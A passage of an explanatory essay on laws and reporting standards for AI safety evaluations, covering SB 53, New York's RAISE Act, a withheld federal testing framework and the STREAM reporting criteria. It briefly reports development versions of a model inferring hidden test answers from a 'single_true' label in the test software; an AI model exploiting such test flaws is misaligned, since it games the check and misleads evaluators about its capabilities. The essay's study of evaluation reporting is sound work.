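California has relied more on publication. *California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess their thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

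When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put these summaries in an ordinary model card.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Hateful or sexual replies in a chatbot fall far short of this definition, so Google has no duty under SB 53 to measure, report, keep or publish its multilingual violation rate.

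The biological weapons rate is within the law's scope, but the developer could still withhold it. The developer's own framework determines which tests it runs, and the law requires a summary of the results but doesn't require the summary to contain any figures. A summary stating that "safeguard failures fell by 80% and remained within our limits" would arguably be enough.

Developers may redact these published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These terms are better for readers than the ones METR had at Anthropic, under which the company could remove any non-public information.

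But the rules on redaction apply only to information that a developer redacts. If its summary never mentions the failure rate, the developer has redacted nothing, so it owes readers no explanation, and the five-year rule probably does not cover the missing figure. A developer that wants to avoid awkward questions is therefore better off leaving the number out of its first draft than blacking it out later, though a disclosure law should encourage the opposite.

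Even the state learns little under California's SB 53. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The office must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request. For models already on sale, the office receives reports of serious incidents but otherwise has only the public model card. The law doesn't let it demand the underlying data or test a model.

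An earlier version of the bill was stronger. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers replaced public disclosure of assessments of internal use with confidential summaries. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The most useful part of SB 53 for checking a published claim may be its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only California's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the law's revenue threshold for a large developer.

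Suppose the safeguards in the invented example let through only 40% fewer requests. The Attorney General could sue over the 80% claim, and the real rates would probably come out in court. A case would be much harder to win if the 80% was accurate but the failure rate had fallen from 50% to 10%. The Attorney General could argue that leaving out the 10% was misleading, and the company would reply that its statement was true. The ban therefore protects better against false comparisons than against uninformative ones.

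Somebody also has to tell the Attorney General that a claim is suspect. SB 53 protects employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe their company has broken the law and report it to the Attorney General or a federal authority. A company can't use a contract to stop them from reporting. The protection doesn't cover giving the figures to a journalist.

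### New York's version

New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the final, amended text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording on published summaries, permitted redactions and the five-year retention period, so New York would treat both missing rates as California does.

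A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will receive the confidential summaries. These developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

The new office can also write rules, and the Act expressly allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could use this power to require developers to disclose absolute failure rates for the safeguards they rely on in their risk assessments. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power.

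From 2028, New York's office will also produce an annual report for the governor and legislative leaders. California's equivalent, which starts a year earlier, is limited to anonymised and combined information about incidents. New York's report can include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, except information that would compromise trade secrets, security or public safety. The office could therefore report that a company's published claims didn't match its data, although it would first need to see the data.

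The Act also probably contains a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports made "pursuant to" section 1421 from public records requests, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. The matching reference in California's law, which has nearly identical wording, is correct. A court would probably apply the exemption as the legislature intended, but someone who wanted to see the summaries could try arguing that it doesn't cover them.

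### The unpublished federal framework

The federal government has chosen to test models itself. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June, told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

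The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These partners get the model before the public does. The government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

Officials finished the framework around 1 August. Three sources told Axios that the White House didn't plan to publish it and that only participating companies would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

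The lawsuit briefly seemed to be working. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reported that the government had handed over 132 pages, though he called the framework only "very partly" revealed. Protect Democracy also reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

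Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter of refusal, dated 30 October. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Seven pages are the framework itself, dated 31 July. Another seven are a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. The other 46 are messages telling AI companies which partners may have early access.

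The government's stated grounds include national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential commercial information, and the privacy of internal deliberations and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether these grounds are valid. The exemption for commercial information matters most for failure rates. If a company gave the government its rates in confidence, an agency could cite that exemption to refuse a request for them, even if the national security argument failed.

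Neither of the two missing rates clearly falls under this system. The published order covers hacking, not Google's content policies or biological weapons, and it doesn't require companies to submit their own test results. Companies may be asked for more under the secret framework. According to the James Madison Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024 in a separate program, also voluntary, in which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release.

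Even for hacking, the arrangement creates a new kind of threshold claim. If a company announced that its model wasn't a covered frontier model, readers would know neither the score nor the limit, as with Google's child-safety thresholds. The government would have set the limit and measured the score, which is better than a company doing both itself. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the limit was strict.

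Commentators also dispute how voluntary the framework is. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, points out that the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The think tank, a critic of the administration, argues that companies now treat government requests as orders. Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without a plausible basis in statute. Companies under pressure to comply with requests may be giving the government a lot of data that no published rule requires.

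### Where the missing rate ends up

The table follows the biological weapons rate through all four systems. The EU row is for a company that has signed the Code.

| | Must the developer measure it? | Must it give the regulator the level? | Must it keep the level? | Must it publish the level? | Can the regulator say whether the claim was true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, if it is relevant to assessing the risk | Yes | Yes, in its evaluation records | No, a high-level summary is enough | Probably, but it has no duty to |
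| California | Only if its own framework calls for it | No | For five years, if it redacted the figure | No, a summary is enough | Mainly by suing over a false claim |
| New York, from January 2027 | Only if its own framework calls for it | Not unless the new office makes a rule | For five years, if it redacted the figure | Not unless the new office makes a rule | By suing, or possibly in its annual report |
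| US federal | No known duty | No known duty | No known duty | No | No known procedure |

For Google's multilingual rate, the answers under the three American systems would all be "no" or "no known duty". In the EU, the answers depend on whether the violations count as part of a systemic risk. Most of the figures missing from ordinary safety tables concern everyday harms rather than the disasters these laws mostly address.

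### Is confidential reporting worth having?

The best argument for reporting withheld figures to a regulator is that the regulator can learn things a company would never publish. A regulator with the private version of Anthropic's August risk report could have acted at once on the company's doubt about whether its speed-up had passed a factor of two. The public learned of that doubt only in November, through METR.

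Confidentiality also makes some honest reporting possible. California's lawmakers exempted these reports from public records law because, they said, releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is convincing for a rate that attackers could use to find the weakest safeguard. A regulator can also ask every company the same questions, which no single reviewer has been able to do.

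The main argument against confidential reporting is that the public cannot tell a vigilant regulator from an idle one. METR published its criticisms of Anthropic's evidence, so readers could judge both organisations. If California's Office of Emergency Services found a summary unconvincing, it would have no established way to say so. A confidential channel can also replace publication, as happened with internal-use assessments in California.

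Secrecy can also lead to companies being treated unfairly. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that unpublished federal rules favour the large companies that have read them, and reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The Center for American Progress worries about political favouritism. Hypothetically, a president could secretly approve early access for one party's national committee and refuse it to the other's, and outsiders would struggle to detect the decision.

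These objections are strongest against the federal framework, where even the rules are secret, and weaker against the EU's system, where the duties are public and only the companies' answers are confidential. Secret rules are very hard to defend because, while a company's failure rate may be a trade secret or useful to an attacker, a requirement to report it is neither. Secrecy also prevents developers outside the process from preparing for the tests.

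How useful confidential reporting is to outsiders depends on what the regulator does with the figures. The regulator needs the right to obtain the data behind a summary, which the EU has and the American states mostly lack. It must also be required to tell the public what it finds, and none of the four systems clearly requires this. It could do so without revealing the exact rate by confirming the 80% claim and publishing a range for the new rate, as an outside reviewer could.

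## Publishing results in a form that outsiders can check

Outsiders would depend much less on reviewers, proofs and regulators if developers published both failure rates, with enough detail about the test to interpret them. Researchers have proposed several formats. One of the most detailed is for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but much of it would also work for everyday content tests.

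### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria for how developers report these tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist when writing a report, and readers can use them to find what a report leaves out. The criteria cover benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but not experiments in which people attempt a task with a model's help.

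| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test relates to, which scores would rule it in or out, a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions, answer format, who or what graded the answers, how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Exact model version, active safeguards, how testers tried to get the model's best performance |
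| Performance | 3 | The model's score, its uncertainty, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts scored, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, any notable disagreements |

No test is subject to all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting its minimum requirements, and nothing otherwise. The information must all be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the original benchmark paper. This rule would save readers from searching addenda and blog posts for a missing figure.

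A developer that reported only a percentage-point change would almost certainly get no credit for performance, which requires at least a statistic such as the share of questions the model answered correctly. McCaslin and colleagues also prefer human experts to other AI models as the baseline, because a post-AI baseline can "ratchet" upwards with each release.

Developers can omit a hazardous detail from a report without losing credit if they give it to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement about it. They can also black out parts of a sample question. One of the paper's invented examples hides the pathogen, the gene and nearly all of the procedure, but a reader can still see that the question calls for a complete laboratory protocol and is about average in difficulty for the test.

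STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to see its flaws.

### How three reports from 2025 measured up

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published all three before STREAM existed. For eight of the 23 criteria counted, at least one report gave full details on at least one test. For another eight, the best report gave only partial details, and no report met the remaining seven.

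Most individual tests scored much lower than that. OpenAI met at least the minimum on 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

Stein-Perlman's complaint about Google was that it gave no human scores to compare with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Reed and colleagues added published ones. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. (On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version, which flatters the model.)

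OpenAI's omission concerned the same virology test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote. OpenAI asked o3 to pick a single correct answer to each question, and o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires a model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, but the easier format may have hidden the difference. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have mentioned departing from it.

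Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

None of the three companies gave a sample question, a full account of how it had prompted the model, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed its conclusion. Each could also have followed its rivals in reporting more. Only Google gave confidence intervals for the virology test, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores.

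These grades involve judgement. All three graders had helped write STREAM, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. They also picked companies that were already relatively open, so reporting across the industry was probably worse.

OpenAI has since filled some of these gaps. It tested GPT-6 Astra on SecureBio's harder format and reported a score of 55.78%, compared with an average of 22.1% for human virologists. It also gave its warning threshold, 31%, about what a virologist at the 80th percentile would score.

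OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) also discloses the rule behind its conclusion. The model fell below the threshold on two of three tests for the most dangerous biological capabilities, so OpenAI skipped the third, which couldn't have changed the outcome under its majority rule. Readers can therefore work out which scores would have led to a different decision.

OpenAI's descriptions of Astra's four laboratory-troubleshooting tests still include no sample question and don't explain how the company prompted the model. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broader set of tests, but that breadth doesn't show how well OpenAI describes them. OpenAI's rivals haven't necessarily made similar progress. Google's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, still lacked an average score from its expert testing.

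### Results before and after safeguards

A well-documented score can still mislead if readers don't know whether the developer's safeguards were switched on. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish both how capable the model is of causing harm without safeguards and how often the protected model complies with dangerous requests. Each combination of these results has different implications for a release.

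| | Protected model rarely complies | Protected model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Low dangerous capability** | Probably safe to release, even with downloadable weights | May be safe for now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **High dangerous capability** | May be safe to offer through an API if the weights stay secure | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

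At the time, companies rarely published results both with and without safeguards. Google published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without saying how often that version refused. OpenAI published both sets of results for o1.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated their argument with four models that are long out of date. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough that the models almost never refused them. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

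| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 and GPT-4o would have looked equally dangerous if judged only by capability, although GPT-4o complied more than three times as often. Compliance rates alone would have made o1 look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but o1 was far more capable in chemistry, so an attacker who got past its safeguards would have gained more.

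The compliance figures are imprecise. A model that complied with five of 39 requests (13%) could have a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 27%. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) used 20% as an illustrative limit, which Bowen and colleagues call arbitrary in a summary of the paper. The test is too small to show that the three better models were below that limit, though their gap from GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance.

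OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra include a more recent example. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the warning threshold of 80%. But it had refused to answer 16 of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. These scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, so Astra would have reached the threshold if it knew the answers to 10 of the questions it refused. A developer that published only the first score could truthfully say that its model was below the threshold.

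Testing a model without safeguards doesn't always give a higher score. On a protein-prediction test, the standard version of OpenAI's Astra scored 0.40, while a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse, scored 0.35. The extra training may have made the model slightly worse, or the difference may be noise. OpenAI used the higher figure as its result, which is the cautious choice when testing what a model can do.

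Some people object that one of the two tests is enough, since refusal rates hardly matter if a model can't help anyone build a weapon. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal rates show whether the safeguards will be ready for the next, more capable model. That is a good reason for companies to run both tests, but a weaker reason to require them to publish both. The case for publishing both is much stronger when the model could help someone build a weapon and the company's claim of safety depends on its safeguards.

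### A minimum disclosure for a relative claim

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for capability tests, but much of it fits a comparison of violation rates. The table below adapts it to such a comparison and adds failure counts for both models. This list isn't a published proposal, and all the entries are invented. The 5.4-point rise matches the one Google reported for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the other figures are not estimates of Google's.

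| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model versions | Old: A-1, released 4 May. New: A-2, released 1 September |
| Safeguards | Safety training only; separate filters switched off for both models |
| Baseline | A-1, rerun on the current test |
| Prompt set | 500 questions, each in 20 languages, written to provoke violations; not a sample of real use |
| Number of trials | 10,000 prompts per model, one response to each |
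| Failures | Old: 210. New: 750 |
| Grader accuracy | People confirmed 161 of the old model's 210 flags and 704 of the new model's 750. In 2,000 unflagged responses from each model, they found 4 missed violations for the old and 17 for the new |
| Uncertainty | Rise of 5.4 points, 95% interval 4.8 to 6.0, treating prompts as independent |
| Changes since the last report | 60 of the 500 questions replaced; grading instructions unchanged |
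| Redactions | Prompts withheld to keep them out of training data; a named reviewer read 200 of them |

The old model failed on 210 / 10,000 = 2.1% of the prompts and the new one on 750 / 10,000 = 7.5%. The rise is 5.4 percentage points, and the new model fails about 3.6 times as often (750 / 210). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.021 × 0.979 / 10,000 + 0.075 × 0.925 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0030,

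or 0.30 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.6, so the interval runs from roughly 4.8 to 6.0 points. The rise is real on this test, and few readers would call it slight.

Readers can also use the other entries to check the developer's arithmetic. The prompt-set entry lists only 500 distinct questions, and a model that fails on one in English is more likely to fail on it in Portuguese. If a model's results on the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the interval widens to about 4.4 to 6.4 points. The developer's interval was too narrow, but the conclusion still holds.

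The grader entry changes the result more. Four missed violations in 2,000 unflagged responses suggest about 20 in all 9,790, so the old model had roughly 161 + 20 = 181 real violations, or 1.8%. The same calculation gives 7.8% for the new model, which is about 6 points higher and 4.3 times the old rate. That ratio is uncertain because the old model's correction depends on just four responses. The old model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7% to 2.1%.

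OpenAI's recent cards show why a developer should list changes to the test. The virology set had 350 questions in August and 322 in September, and OpenAI's description of the test doesn't explain the difference. Leaving out 28 questions may have been reasonable, but if they were unusually easy or hard, the scores in the two cards aren't comparable.

OpenAI was much more open about a protein-binding test that it was retiring. Each question had five candidates, only one of which worked, and the test was meant to hide that number from the model. Some development versions of the model inferred it from a label in the test software containing the phrase "single_true". OpenAI published the scores one last time and explained the flaw. Astra's card also has a dated change log, where OpenAI recorded that it had corrected a set of health scores after finding a mistake in the test's configuration.

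### When the exact rates stay private

A company with a good reason to withhold exact rates can still publish something more useful than a bare comparison. The table uses the invented results above to show five ways to do this.

| Format | What the developer might publish | What it reveals | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate bands | "Old model: 1–5%. New model: 5–10%" | The approximate level for both models | A large change can stay within a band, and a tiny one can cross a boundary |
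| Upper bound | "The new model fails on less than 9% of prompts" | The worst case on this test | The bound may be very loose, and it shows no trend |
| Disclosed threshold | "Our limit is 10%, and the new model passed" | The standard the company applied | Both models pass, although failures more than tripled |
| Fixed reference model | "The new model fails 3.6 times as often as A-1, our permanent reference" | A trend that readers can follow through several reports | The reference may be very safe or very unsafe |
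| Named reviewer's confirmation | "The reviewer saw both rates and confirmed the rise" | Someone outside the company checked the figures | The reviewer may have checked less than readers assume |

Two of these are published proposals. Bowen and colleagues want companies to say, at a minimum, whether a model crosses specific thresholds. STREAM proposes confirmation by an independent party, and Bowen and colleagues suggest something similar, in which government institutes would write public summaries of confidential results. Neither paper proposes the other three, which are options for a company that wants to keep its exact rates private.

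**Rate bands** are the simplest way to give both models' levels. The company should fix the boundaries before the test, because otherwise it could choose them so that both models fall in the same band. It should also know that a band reveals more when readers have the point difference too. If the old rate is between 1% and 5%, the new one is between 5% and 10%, and the rise is 5.4 percentage points, then the new rate must be at least 6.4%. The new model therefore fails between 2.2 and 6.4 times as often as the old one. That range is wide, but it shows that the failure rate at least doubled.

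**An upper bound** is enough for a customer who only needs to know that failures are below some level. In the example, a bound of 8% would be slightly too low, because the 95% interval for the new model's rate extends to just over 8%. A bound of 9% allows for sampling error, though not for every possible grader error. A bound of 50% would also be true, but too loose to be of much use.

A threshold has one advantage over an upper bound, since the company can choose it before seeing the results. Bowen and colleagues say thresholds should be set in advance, but they don't clearly require companies to publish them. If the threshold isn't published, readers learn little more from a pass than from Google's child-safety claims. The company must also state which score it compared with the threshold, because Astra scored above or below 80% depending on how OpenAI counted refusals.

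**A fixed reference model** would let readers add up the changes in Google's model cards. The company would keep one old model unchanged, rerun it on every version of the test, and publish its failure rate, even if only as a band. If the prompts got harder for all models alike, that rate would rise, and readers would see that the test had changed.

OpenAI already does part of this. When it revised some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it reran Astra on the revised tests and added the results to the card. But its comparison scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models, so the reference can change between reports. To keep the reference fixed, a company would have to archive an exact version of the model.

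Even an archived reference model has weaknesses. Ratios become unstable if the reference almost never fails, because a few extra failures can double its rate. New prompts may also be harder for one model than for the other, especially if the company based them on the reference model's known mistakes. A reference with downloadable weights would help, because reviewers could run it without asking the company for access.

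A reviewer's confirmation is only as useful as its description of what the reviewer did. SecureBio set a useful example when it reported that it had tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, and that OpenAI had disabled its biological content filter for the tests. Readers can therefore tell that SecureBio measured what the model could do, not how well the filter worked. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on a later model, gives scores from PhD-level experts for comparison.

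UK AISI also examined GPT-5.5 but couldn't run the tests needed to verify that the final configuration was effective, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The company could truthfully have said that two respected organisations had examined its model before release, and many readers would have assumed that someone had verified the final product. A reviewer who confirms a company's results should therefore name the version and safeguards tested, and say which of the company's figures they recalculated.

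For ordinary violation rates, the best combination is probably a band for each model and a named reviewer who has seen the exact figures. Readers can see from the bands roughly how often each model fails, and the reviewer can confirm that the company didn't choose the boundaries after seeing the results.

### Cost, hazards, gaming and false comparisons

Reporting these details should take little time, which matters because developers often write safety reports under commercial deadlines. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that many criteria needed only a few sentences. They also supply a three-page template. For the invented comparison, the developer would already have nearly everything in the table, because it needs the failure counts to calculate the change.

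Checking the grader is the expensive part. Reading 2,000 unflagged responses from each model would take about 67 hours at a minute each, and the company would need people who read all 20 languages. The cost would be significant for a small developer but minor for Google, whose staff already review flagged responses. Human baselines can cost more because they require recruiting experts. SecureBio recruited 36 virologists for its test, but developers can reuse the virologists' scores as long as the test stays the same.

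The objection about hazards is more serious for weapons tests. An attacker might find useful details in a report, or learn from a high score that a model is worth trying. Redaction and a statement from an independent party reduce the first danger reasonably well. They work less well against the second, because the score itself is what would attract attackers, so it may be better to publish only a range or whether the score passed a threshold. Neither danger is much of a reason to withhold the results of everyday content tests.

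Companies can also learn to fill in a form without becoming more informative. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for specifics, such as what experience the question-writers had, rather than a general account of the test's development. But a company that reports every detail of an easy test can still score well for completeness. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes another reporting format, uses the term "safetywashing" for the danger that developers will treat such a score as evidence that the test was rigorous.

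No format can stop a company from inventing its results. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. A standard form does make fraud riskier, because an employee, reviewer or regulator could disprove a false count of 210 failures much more easily than a vague phrase such as "regressed slightly".

The last objection is that a standard layout would make unlike results look comparable and so encourage misleading rankings of companies. The risk is real, because o3 scored 59% on one version of a virology test and 44% on another. Putting the description of the prompts beside the rates would help careful readers, but it wouldn't prevent misleading headlines.

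Leaving details out doesn't solve this problem. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal despite the similar name, tried to summarise Google's published results for Gemini Flash 2.0. The information was split between a blog post and developer documentation, and for some scores there was no way to tell what the metric was or how Google had prompted the model. People will compare companies whatever the format, but a fuller report at least lets them find out when a comparison is invalid.
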